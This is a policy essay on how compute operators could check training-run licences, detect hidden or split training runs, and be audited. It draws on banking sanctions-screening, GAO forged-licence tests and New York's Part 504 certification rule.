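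A cruder test may be harder to fool. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot reduce the operations, speed and network capacity it needs. They would set a threshold for each of the three and treat a job as training if it exceeds them all, as potential training if it exceeds one or two, and as needing no attention if it exceeds none. They accept more false alarms to get fewer misses because few companies can afford runs of this size.

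Under that cautious approach, most large chatbot services would count as potential training, and their owners would have to show otherwise. A company might do so by accepting slower connections between its chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, examine caps on a cluster's internal network as a way to prevent large-scale training while the owner goes on serving customers. Such a cap would be weaker evidence that the owner isn't training with low-communication methods like DiLoCo.

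Training and use may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that classification depends on the two leaving different traces, which may become less distinct as their designs converge. Developers also improve finished models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, and much of that computation looks like ordinary use. The licensing body would have to decide whether those operations count toward the maximum, since an operator can't settle that with a better sensor.

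### What the chips themselves could prove

Readings from the chips are reasonably trustworthy when the operator controls the machines and the customer controls only its own programs. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own operating systems, which gives the operator less control. The readings also don't help a regulator much if the operator is training its own model and has a reason to alter them. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this last case needs three protections in the hardware: a tamper-proof way to read the counters, a signed channel for the readings, and a check that the monitoring software is the approved version.

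An outside sensor like the one on the H200 avoids some of these problems because the regulator can own it, but it requires physical access to the machines and probably someone on site all the time. That might be reasonable for the few companies that train in their own data centers, but excessive for everyone else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests whether delays in computing and memory access can show how busy a chip is when neither the chip's software nor the host machine can be trusted. The results are statistical hints of use, which could support an investigation but would hardly justify stopping a run.

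Some proposals would let the chip enforce the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a digital key that unlocks a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another key. Tallberg's reservation would come to 4.8 × 10^21 operations for each of its 25,000 chips. The registry would need a way to move allowances between chips, because some would fail during the run and be replaced. The operator would also still have to know which chips were training, since the key limits how much a chip computes but doesn't show what the computation is for.

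Whoever issued the keys would have great power over AI companies, so the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* depends on a trusted authority to control renewals. Chip makers could put the limit in a chip's built-in software or in its hardware. The hardware version would resist tampering better but take longer to arrive. Outside checks on chips have a precedent in a US export rule in the Federal Register (2026), which requires a third-party laboratory to review certain advanced chips before they can be shipped to China. A regime that had to start with today's chips would still depend mainly on the operator's own meters.

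### Resellers and runs split between operators

Tallberg could have rented its chips from a reseller. Microsoft and Paxos both relied on intermediaries for facts about customers, and the registry would let the operator avoid their mistake. The operator should accept a reservation only in the name of the company doing the training, and Tallberg, not the reseller, would confirm it. The operator could still meter the chips because it owns the machines. During the contract, a reseller could pass 10,000 chips from one customer to another overnight, so the contract should forbid this until the operator has repeated the check.

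Runs split between unconnected operators are much harder to detect. The registry prevents a licence holder from using the same allowance twice, but a developer hiding its run would not show a licence. If it rented 750 chips from each of ten operators, none would have a reason to query the registry.

Seferis and Fist propose that operators report smaller jobs to a central body, which would add them up for each customer. They suggest a reporting threshold of 10^24 operations where the legal threshold is 10^26. Each of the ten operators would reach the reporting threshold after about a month, when the whole run was only a tenth complete. The central body would combine consecutive jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch every kind of splitting they considered except one in which the parts hardly communicate, but they reasoned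 through the cases and did not test the method on real customers.

Seferis and Fist's proposal would produce many reports. A customer using about 63 H100s for a year, at a cost of $1.1 million, would reach 10^24 operations. Computers could add up the reported operations, and staff would see only the combinations that came near the legal threshold. But data traffic between sites is becoming weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because Google and others have lawful reasons to split a run across sites. The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten operators can host the largest runs. A developer trying to hide would prefer smaller operators, which would have to report too.

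Seferis and Fist suggest that the reports use identifiers instead of customers' names, which would work only if every operator used the same identifier for the same customer. The licensing body should therefore issue the identifiers and link them to each company's ultimate owner. Otherwise, ten front companies with ten identifiers would look like ten small customers. Paxos failed to connect 11 businesses in one strip mall even though it had all their files, and the licensing body would have to find such connections with less information about each customer.

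Operators could instead share data with one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks do this when they suspect money laundering, and protects them from lawsuits over it. Sharing would be more awkward among compute operators, because several of them develop AI models and would learn about their rivals' plans. Replacing a customer's name with an identifier would not hide much, because there are so few customers at this scale that a competitor could probably guess the company from the size and dates of a job. It would be safer for operators to send the reports to a public body.

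Without some form of information sharing, operators have little evidence to work with. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests watching how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses, but expects this to be difficult if cloud companies do not pool their information. It also judges that progress on customer checks and monitoring is too slow. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or intelligence agencies to search for hidden runs. Either approach would shift the checking from the operator to someone else, and skilled evaders might still avoid detection by internet providers.

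### When the registry is down

OFAC requires companies to report blocked property and rejected transactions through an online system. In 2024 some commenters asked it to delay that requirement until it had made the system reliable, and OFAC replied that it had not experienced reliability problems. A late report on a frozen payment does little harm because the money stays where it is, but an outage at the licence registry could delay every large training run in the world.

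If the registry fails to answer, the operator should hold new jobs but let a running job with a valid reservation continue for a limited time. Releasing chips for new jobs during an outage would give anyone without a licence a motive to attack the registry. The licensing body could define the limit for running jobs in operations instead of hours. An allowance of 2 percent of the reservation would give Tallberg a little over two days, and a cluster performing 3 × 10^20 operations per second about two hours.

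Registry outages would be more serious if chips enforced their own licences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a design in which chips periodically send out certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in time. A long registry outage would then slow every such chip, including those of compliant developers, unless each chip carried some spare allowance.

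### Wrongful holds and appeals

Banks often block the wrong person's money, and OFAC's procedure for releasing it is a poor model for a training run. The bank can ask OFAC for a Compliance Release, but the customer must apply for a specific licence. Commenters on the 2024 rule asked for a deadline, such as 30 days, but OFAC declined to set one because each request may need a different amount of review. Discussing how quickly it decides whether a reported transaction is blocked, OFAC said that the security risk of releasing blocked property outweighed the benefit of managing customers' expectations.

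This reasoning is weaker for training runs. Money released by mistake may never be recovered, whereas a licensed run that resumes by mistake adds less than 1 percent a day to Tallberg's total, and the operator can pause it again. Delay is also far more expensive. Tallberg's cluster costs $1.2 million a day to rent, and the developer may lose its lead over competitors while the run is paused.

The rules could therefore depend on the kind of dispute:

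- If the operator finds its own error, such as a mistyped date, it should release the run at once and notify the licensing body. OFAC allows something similar when a bank determines that nobody ever had a valid blockable interest in the property.
- If the licence is valid and the argument concerns the count, the licensing body should decide within two days. If it missed the deadline, the run would resume with its meter on.
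- If the customer has no valid licence, the run should stay paused for as long as the appeal takes.

In each case, the customer should be able to appeal directly, because the operator may have no reason to want the appeal to succeed. An operator that competes with its customer might welcome the delay, as SpaceX might with Anthropic. During a hold, the operator should not be allowed to rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. It should have legal protection if it acted in good faith, as US sanctions law already provides for companies that block property. Otherwise, the threat of a lawsuit over millions of dollars in lost time would discourage operators from pausing training runs.

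### Confidentiality against inspection

Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for operators to have routine, direct access to customers' code and data. According to Egan and Heim, some cloud companies have made such access impossible by selling "confidential compute" services that keep the operator from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim expect an industry backlash against any rule that seriously weakens privacy, and cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as an example of the tension.

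The licence assumed here can mostly stay within those limits, because it restricts the amount, time and place of the computation but not its content. The operator can measure all three from outside. The registry can confirm that a job fits the licence without showing the operator what else the licence allows. In return, the operator can send daily totals and keep the detailed readings to itself.

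Even totals are sensitive, because a register showing when every leading developer would finish its next model, and how large the model would be, would be valuable to competitors, investors and foreign spies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also warns that some ways of verifying computation could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. One safeguard it mentions is to use only data that companies supply voluntarily, with no remote control. However, a compulsory licence also has to work for developers that don't want to prove their honesty.

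A sensible compromise would be to inspect only when the parties can't resolve a discrepancy in other ways. If a chatbot company's chip activity looked like training for a week and its explanation was unconvincing, the licensing body could send an inspector to determine whether the job was training and report nothing else. The inspector should not work for the operator, which may compete with the company. Confidential computing might eventually make most visits unnecessary. Many modern chips have a sealed area where a customer can run a program and prove a single fact about it, such as the number of operations, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in production.

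Inspection would be much harder to avoid if licences restricted what a model could learn, for example by forbidding training on data about dangerous viruses. An operator could not check that condition from power and network readings. Either an inspector would have to examine the data, or the developer would have to prove its contents with techniques that are still experimental.

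## How could the checks be tested and audited?

A company that rarely finds a violation can't tell from its own records whether its checks work. Of the British financial firms that told their supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they used automated or repeated sanctions screening, 95 percent had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98 percent had found none among their payments, according to the authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). Most of them probably have no sanctioned customers, but a firm with a broken filter would also report no matches. A compute operator might go years without meeting an unlicensed training run, so it too would need to test its checks deliberately.

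### How banks test their systems

Recor's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* describes three ways banks can carry out the independent audits that OFAC recommends and the end-to-end tests that New York requires. Auditors can put a new transaction through the system and see which controls respond, watch staff at work, or inspect documents for the required approvals.

To test a detection rule, the auditor writes sample cases, records the expected results, and runs the cases through the software. The auditor also checks that every source system delivers its records and lists any that are missing, because a rule cannot flag payments that never reach it. The FCA describes a bank where a broken connection between two internal systems left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the fault, and the bank found it only in a later review.

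Standard Chartered agreed to pay $300 million in 2014 after failing at this kind of testing. American Banker reported that an independent monitor, whom New York's regulator had installed under a 2012 settlement, found many errors in the bank's rulebook for spotting high-risk transactions. In an announcement that Webb-site reproduces, the regulator blamed inadequate testing before and after the bank introduced its detection system. The regulator also made the bank's New York branch stop clearing dollars for high-risk retail business clients in Hong Kong.

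Banks can check whether an alert threshold is set correctly by having investigators review a sample of cases that fell just below it. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank ran such tests from 2007 until April 2012, because it had capped the number of alerts its software produced each month. In November 2011, its staff concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank stopped the tests instead of raising the caps. It had only about 30 investigators, and the caps let it avoid hiring more. When it later reviewed a sample of past activity, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of transactions that the suppressed alerts would have covered.

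The bank's supervisor had also recommended an independent check of the monitoring software, but the employee who managed the software prepared the check and asked a colleague to review it. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive. An auditor who reported only to that officer would have been in a weak position, even if the audit's tests were excellent.

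### The FCA's test of screening software

In June 2022 the FCA began widely using a tool that tests firms' sanctions screening. Two KPMG consultants, writing for the banking trade body UK Finance in 2023, explain that the FCA prepares artificial records, which each firm loads into its own screening system. The FCA can then compare the alerts with the sanctioned names it planted. The same data can go to any number of firms, so the method is much quicker than interviews and document reviews. The FCA had used the tool on 35 institutions by the time of an interview with Couvée, reported in *Amid Russia's War on Ukraine, UK Regulator Steps Up Scrutiny*.

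The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported early results in which some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official UK list, and some firms could not justify the omissions. By May 2026 the FCA had assessed sanctions controls at more than 150 firms, partly with this tool. When a name matched the list exactly, 90 percent of alerts identified the right person or company, compared with 75 percent when the spelling differed slightly. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they don't measure how many listed names produced no alert.

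Many of the failures had ordinary causes. Some systems skipped one-word names or names containing digits. Others could not handle very long names, or gave a lower score to a name with a title attached. Several firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had failed.

The KPMG consultants warn against taking the scores at face value. In their experience, most low scores come from how a firm ran the test or from a deliberate choice about how loosely to match names. They have an interest in saying so, since they advise firms to hire outside testers to prepare for the FCA. But the warning is reasonable and applies to data centers too, so an operator that fails a planted test should have a chance to explain why before the licensing body draws conclusions.

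### What carries over to a data center

The framework's principle of independent testing applies unchanged to compute operators. The engineers who maintain an operator's meters and scheduling software should not test them. Auditors should send their results to the licensing body as well as to the operator's managers, so that nobody can end an embarrassing test as U.S. Bank did.

The duty to repair weaknesses promptly carries over too, but the operator would have to move faster than banks often do. In 2025, British firms took an average of 116 days to report a possible sanctions breach after identifying it. At that pace, an operator that discovered an unlicensed 93-day training run on its first day would report it about three weeks after the run ended. If a tester gets chips with a forged licence, the operator should immediately have a second person confirm every new licence by hand until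 the operator has found the fault.

Testing the data feeds is, if anything, easier for an operator than for a bank, because an auditor can run a computation of known size. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 10,000 rows each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the ordinary method. A million such multiplications would keep one H100 busy for a little over an hour and should add 2 × 10^18 operations to the customer's total. If the total rises by only half that, the meter is wrong. The auditor should repeat the test on machines picked at random, and again whenever the operator installs a new type of chip. If readings from a new hall of machines never reached the meter, the failure would be equivalent to the bank's broken connection.

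The auditor could also review jobs just below the threshold for full checks. If that threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations, there would be few enough jobs between 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 to examine every one and check whether the customer has related accounts elsewhere.

A tester can check sanctions screening by turning each name on OFAC's published list into dozens of misspellings whose correct result is known, but nobody has a similar library of known unlicensed training runs. Licensed runs can fill part of the gap because they use the same kind of computation as unlicensed runs. An auditor could hide a real run's licence from the detection software and see whether the software recognizes the job as training. This test costs almost nothing, but it shows only whether the operator can detect training that nobody has tried to hide.

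### Planted jobs and forged licences

The closest precedent for testing a licence check comes from sales of radioactive materials. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and some states license people to possess these materials, and a seller is supposed to check the buyer's licence. Starting in 2020, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up five shell companies with websites and made counterfeit licences from images online, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two vendors accepted the forgeries, and a third order failed because someone recognized the licence as fake.

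GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that the investigators paid for category 3 quantities of the material and refused the shipments on delivery. Category 3 purchases face looser checks than those in the more dangerous categories 1 and 2. By buying from more than one vendor, the investigators showed that a criminal might collect a category 2 quantity without facing the stricter checks. An earlier test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security*, exposed the same weakness when one of three fictitious companies obtained a licence and then commitments from sellers that added up to a category 2 quantity.

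In 2022, GAO recommended immediately requiring vendors to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC's commissioners could not reach a decision on a draft rule in March 2024, and two years later nothing further had happened. Planted tests can find a weakness quickly, but someone must have the power and the will to fix it.

A licensing body could test compute operators in the same way. Its testers would pose as developers and ask for a large block of chips with a forged licence, an expired one, a real licence number belonging to another company, or a valid licence that names a different data center. These tests would be cheap because a working system refuses the order before releasing any chips, and the tester can cancel any order the operator accepts. Only one or two people at the operator should know about a test, and they should not work in sales.

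It costs more to test whether an operator notices undeclared training, because the tester has to run planted jobs on real chips. A six-hour training job on 2,000 H100s costs $24,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the operator catches all of 20 planted jobs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86 percent, because a system with that rate would catch 20 in a row about one time in 20. The operator would have to catch 59 in a row before it could reasonably claim a rate of at least 95 percent. Those 59 jobs would cost about $1.4 million, so operators that use the same software could share the cost and the results.

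### Hiring a team to hide a run

Planted jobs run under a false name but don't disguise the training itself. A developer trying to avoid the licence would disguise it, so the licensing body should also hire people to attempt that. Security companies similarly employ "red teams" to break into clients' networks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that many methods of telling training from ordinary use by a chip's power draw or data traffic would be easy to fool. For example, a well-funded developer might accept 20 percent slower training to make it look like a chatbot service. A red team could test the checks by trying this, adding fake activity between training steps, or renting chips through resellers and front companies.

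Testing for run-splitting would be the most expensive test. If the team copied the earlier ten-operator example, it would spend about $11 million, a tenth of the price of a full 10^26 run, before it reached the proposed reporting threshold at each operator. An international body could afford this about once a year, but individual operators could not. The licensing body would have to authorize the test, because otherwise the team would be committing the offence it was imitating, and the team should delete whatever it trained.

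The team's recordings could gradually become the library that operators lack. The licensing body should keep the most successful disguises secret and test operators' software against them, because publishing them would also show evaders what works.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, evaders could probably get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. The paper lists red-teaming among the work still to do. An operator whose checks have passed only tests in which nobody tried to evade them should therefore not assume that they would catch a determined evader.

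### A million jobs and 20 unlicensed runs

Software that performs well in tests can still raise thousands of false alarms. Suppose operators worldwide run 1,000,000 jobs a year, of which 20 are unlicensed training runs. Their software detects 95 percent of the unlicensed runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It raises 19 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 530 is real. If each alert takes an engineer one day to investigate, the operators need about 45 full-time engineers to check them all.

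The 1 percent is optimistic, given that the chip-reading software tested by Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged about 3 percent of samples.

If the operators check only the 400 largest jobs, and all 20 unlicensed runs are among them, the same software raises 19 true alerts and about 4 false ones. A larger share of the alerts are true because unlicensed runs are more common among these jobs. However, some developers may have split their runs into smaller jobs. The last column assumes that 8 of the 20 runs were split.

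| | All 1,000,000 jobs | Largest 400, with all 20 unlicensed runs among them | Largest 400, with 12 of the 20 among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 19 | about 11 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.2 percent | 83 percent | 75 percent |
| Unlicensed runs missed | 1 | 1 | about 9 |

An operator could therefore have a reassuring list of alerts while missing nearly half the unlicensed runs.

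An auditor should be wary of any operator that reports only its accuracy, because software that never raised an alert would classify 999,980 of the million jobs correctly, or 99.998 percent. The useful figures are the share of planted runs that the operator caught and the number of innocent customers it flagged.

### Counting chips, hours and electricity

An auditor can also look for hidden training without examining individual jobs. The auditor works out how much computing the data center could have done, subtracts the uses the operator can explain, and checks whether the remainder is big enough to matter.

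Suppose the Norwegian operator in the earlier example owns 40,000 H100s, and its records for a 30-day month show the following:

| Use | H100s | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tallberg AI's licensed run | 25,000 | 18.0 million |
| Other customers | 8,000 | 5.8 million |
| Idle or under repair | 7,000 | 5.0 million |
| Total | 40,000 | 28.8 million |

The auditor first counts the machines and compares their serial numbers with the chip maker's sales records, because the operator could otherwise leave a hall of chips out of the table. Then the auditor checks the electricity bill. If a busy H100 uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and an idle one uses 0.4, the data center should have used about 32,900 megawatt-hours that month. If 5,000 of the chips reported as idle were training a model, the data center would have used about 3,200 megawatt-hours more, or 10 percent.

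An auditor should be able to notice a 10 percent difference in the electricity bill, but hot weather and changes in the mix of jobs would hide a much smaller one. For example, 500 secret chips would add only about 1 percent to the bill, though they would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The electricity check is therefore reasonably good at finding a large hidden run in one building, and its evidence comes from a power company that has no reason to help the operator cheat. The auditor would also have to measure any electricity the site generates itself.

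It is harder to check whether a declared job really needed all the chips it used. An operator or developer could hide a second run inside a licensed one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a test for this:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. The auditor assumes a high figure so that the declared job accounts for as few chip-hours as possible. Tallberg's finished run took 1.35 × 10^26 operations and 75 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at peak. If the auditor thinks a well-run job could reach 60 percent of that, Tallberg's run should have needed only 63 million chip-hours. The other 12 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

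Tallberg is innocent in this example. Its chips ran at about half their peak speed, and the gap came from the auditor's assumption about that speed. Utilization can vary from below 1 percent to about 90 percent depending on the job and the equipment, so the auditor would need figures from similar runs. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The meter may count those repeats although the finished model didn't need them, so a dishonest developer could plausibly blame them for a gap.

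The auditor could settle a serious dispute by repeating part of the declared run on separate machines and comparing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data center that all sides trust, which would report only whether the declaration was correct. But the developer would have to hand over its code and partly trained model, and nobody has yet built a data center that rival governments both trust. Less intrusively, an inspector could review the code once while recording the job's power use, then check only that later power use still fits the recording.

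### Comparing one operator's records with another's

The eight split runs in the million-job example would pass all of these checks at a single building, so someone also has to compare records across operators.

The licensing body could do part of this automatically with the usage reports described earlier. An auditor can add outside evidence, starting with the developer's accounts. Suppose a developer tells investors that it spent $300 million on computing, but operators' reports show only $200 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the missing $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 9 × 10^25 operations. The developer may have paid higher prices or bought its own chips, which it could show with invoices.

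The auditor could also compare what an operator sold to a reseller with what the reseller's customers say they bought. GAO's shell companies succeeded partly because no vendor had to know what the others had sold.

A single auditor could check several operators, as accounting firms audit rival companies, and pass on only the discrepancies. This would keep customer records away from competitors. The auditor would know more about the AI industry than almost anyone else, so it would need strict rules on confidentiality and on which jobs its staff could take after leaving.

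### Who could audit, and what they would need to see

Operators' own audit departments know the systems and are already on site, so they could do the routine work, such as testing meters, sampling below thresholds and checking that staff followed the procedures for alerts. Outside auditors would have to test anything the operator has a reason to get wrong, including its own training runs and those of companies it has invested in.

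Few organizations have all the skills needed to audit these checks. Accounting firms know how to test controls but seldom employ people who can read the records of a large cluster. AI evaluation groups know more about models than about data centers. The most practical arrangement is for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the conclusion and hire specialists for the chips, the electricity and the ownership checks.

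*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar teams for AI developers. It covers a company's safety and security practices in general, including undisclosed training, and defines four levels of confidence that an audit can offer.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about computing | Could it find an undisclosed training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | No |
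| 2, moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocated its computing | No |
| 3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and a full account of computing use, monitored continuously | Yes, if it is large and the monitoring works |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Yes, even if the company tries hard to deceive |

A compute operator would need at least level 3, because the audit is meant to find undeclared runs. Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. An operator might reach these levels sooner than a developer, because its auditor would not have to judge whether a model is safe.

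At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. An oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms, which could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

The auditor would need customers' code or data only in rare disputes, but it would need to see a lot else:

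- the chip inventory and the machines themselves
- electricity meters and bills
- contracts, invoices and ownership records
- the scheduler's history and the registry's answers
- every alert, with the reason that staff gave for closing it
- the staff, in private interviews

### Could an international inspector rely on an operator's audit?

An inspector could rely on an operator's audit for much of the routine evidence. If independent auditors have tested 500 meters, the inspector could choose 25 at random and repeat the tests. If the results agree, there would be little reason to repeat the other 475. The inspector would need the auditor's working papers as well as its conclusions, and the right to place test orders without telling the auditor or the operator.

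The audit alone would not be enough where a government might help the operator cheat, because the government could order the operator, the power company and the local auditor to keep consistent false records. Brundage and colleagues say that level 3 assumes at least one honest and competent auditor, and that a very skeptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed level 4 partly for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. It uses several audit teams that share no suppliers or tools, and includes taking apart sample chips to look for tampering.

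*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on continuous on-site checks of total chip use at declared data centers instead of operators' audits. Governments would accept these checks, and the treaty's own technical body would oversee them. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. If the technical body decided that it could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

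That rule protects the treaty from uncertainty at the operator's expense. Turning off a cluster the size of Tallberg's would cost $1.2 million a day in lost rent, possibly because of a weakness in the inspectors' methods rather than anything the operator did. The rule would also give operators a strong reason to help develop better methods. A licensing regime among friendly countries could probably accept audits with spot checks and keep continuous inspection for sites where those had failed or the government was uncooperative.

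Inspectors could also interview data center staff, since a secret training run would be hard to hide from the people who manage the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving them a safe way to report violations. Every relevant employee would visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Any reward would depend on independent confirmation, to discourage false accusations. The method needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened they are.

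## Should senior officers certify the program, as New York requires?

Every April, directors or senior officers of New York's banks and money transmitters sign a statement that their monitoring and filtering programs comply with Part 504. The idea is worth copying for compute operators' licence checks, because it gives a named person a reason to find out whether the checks work before an inspector does. New York's wording is a poor model, though, because a bank that knows of a serious fault cannot truthfully sign the statement and has no alternative one to sign.

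### How section 504.4 came about

The idea came from Benjamin Lawsky, who headed the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) until 2015. An independent monitor had found that one large bank's software missed millions of suspicious transactions. In *Financial Federalism*, a speech at Columbia Law School, Lawsky (2015) blamed such failures on incompetence or on managers who deliberately made their filters less sensitive. He suggested randomly auditing banks' systems and, since DFS couldn't audit every bank at once, also having senior executives personally vouch for them. He modeled the executives' certification on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Part 504 includes the certification but not the random audits.

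According to Recor, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced the proposed rule in December 2015 as an anti-terrorism measure. Only the chief compliance officer or an equivalent could sign the certification, and an officer who filed an "incorrect or false" one could face criminal penalties. Read literally, "incorrect" covered honest mistakes. The Electronic Transactions Association's *Letter to New York Department of Financial Services re Proposed Rules* pointed out this risk and contrasted the proposal with federal rules, which accept that no single program suits every company.

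DFS softened the rule before adopting it in June 2016. The main changes appear in a marked-up copy of NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*:

| | Proposal, December 2015 | Final rule, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief compliance officer or equivalent | Every director, or one or more senior officers |
| Criminal penalties | Possible for an "incorrect or false" certification | Not mentioned |
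| "To the best of" the signer's knowledge | Applies to the whole form | Applies only to the statement that the program complies |
| Records supporting the certification | No specific rule | Keep for five years |
| Changing the software to reduce alerts | Forbidden if the aim is to avoid reports or the bank lacks staff to review them | No ban, but the bank must document known weaknesses |

The last change removed a ban that would have covered U.S. Bank's capping of alerts to avoid hiring investigators. But WilmerHale (2016), a law firm that advises banks, noted that the ban would also have stopped them from adjusting software that produced too many false alerts.

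Signers still face some criminal risk. DFS can refer a case to the state attorney general, and New York law separately forbids falsifying a bank's reports, as WilmerHale also noted.

DFS does not seem to have changed the requirement since 2016. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* still had its 2016 wording in December 2024. Lawrence (2026), in *Part 504 Compliance Deadline Fast Approaching for BFSI Firms in New York*, reminded firms that their next certification was due in April 2026.

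### The three statements

The form has three statements, which in plain words are:

1. The directors or senior officers have reviewed whatever documents, reports and opinions they needed from staff, outside vendors and others.
2. They have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the program complies with section 504.3.
3. To the best of their knowledge, the program does comply.

The second statement is the most demanding because the officer must claim to have taken all necessary steps. An officer who never asked any questions could truthfully sign the third, which covers only violations the officer knows about.

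A bank with a known fault may not certify unless it complies in full, according to DFS answers reproduced in Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Issues FAQs on Its New AML Regulation* (2017). The bank need not send explanations with the form, which DFS intends as a stand-alone document.

Suppose a bank discovers in March that a branch's payments have been bypassing the filter, and the repair will take until June. On 15 April it can sign a false statement or miss a compulsory filing. It could sensibly tell DFS informally, but the rule does not provide for that. If the bank had discovered the fault in May, it would not have faced this choice in April.

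### Companies that signed anyway

DFS first publicly criticized a certification in April 2020, in a settlement with the Industrial Bank of Korea. The bank's New York branch had certified its program in April 2018, when it had a plan to fix gaps found by a consultant but had not finished the work. According to Paul, Weiss' *Industrial Bank of Korea Reaches $86 Million AML Resolution* (2020), DFS said the plan was not enough. DFS did not list the certification among the violations, which concerned the branch's wider money-laundering controls and records.

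Robinhood Crypto, part of the trading company Robinhood, was the first company penalized under Part 504. It agreed in August 2022 to pay DFS $30 million, partly for a certification covering 2019. Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto* reports that Robinhood Crypto filed the certification even though the head of anti-money-laundering at an affiliated company had acknowledged that Robinhood Crypto was not in compliance.

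The fault was obvious. Robinhood Crypto was checking about 106,000 transactions a day by hand, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $50 each. Its exception reports covered only customers who traded at least $250,000 in six months. A customer making average trades would have needed about 5,000 in that time to appear in a report. The company filed two suspicious activity reports in the period examiners reviewed.

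In September 2023, Shinhan Bank America agreed to pay DFS $10 million. Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* (2023) lists an incorrect certification under section 504.4 among the violations. DFS had examined the bank seven times in less than ten years. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* reports that Shinhan certified even though it had not completed the fixes it had promised DFS in 2020.

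In all three cases, the company paid the penalty and the certification was one fault among several, so the cases provide little evidence about whether individual signers have reason to worry. They do suggest that requiring a signature did not stop some companies from certifying their programs after their own staff or consultants had found the problem.

### Swedbank's incomplete answers

In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million for giving DFS incomplete answers to two requests for information about the bank's links to Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became known as the Panama Papers. This was the largest recent DFS penalty for misleading the regulator, and it did not involve a certification.

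Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026) describes both answers. In 2016, the New York branch replied as though the question covered only the branch and denied any connection to the law firm, although head office in Sweden already knew that customers of its Baltic subsidiaries had used the firm. In 2018, the bank's outside lawyers told DFS that they would search the whole group, but the bank left out the Baltic subsidiaries without saying so. DFS received no substantial Baltic documents until March 2019, after press reports had revealed the omission.

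Haynes Boone's *New York DFS's $50 Million Swedbank Settlement* (2026) stresses that DFS penalised Swedbank for its lack of candour and never resolved whether the Baltic business had broken money-laundering rules. Some employees had acknowledged that the missing information belonged in the second answer. The settlement bars Swedbank from recovering the penalty from an insurer.

Swedbank paid five times as much for two misleading answers as Shinhan did for years of poor controls and an incorrect certification. Swedbank is much larger, so the comparison is rough. But a specific answer is easier to disprove than a general assurance, because the regulator needs only one document that contradicts it. A compute operator's certificate should therefore state specific facts, including which data centers it covers.

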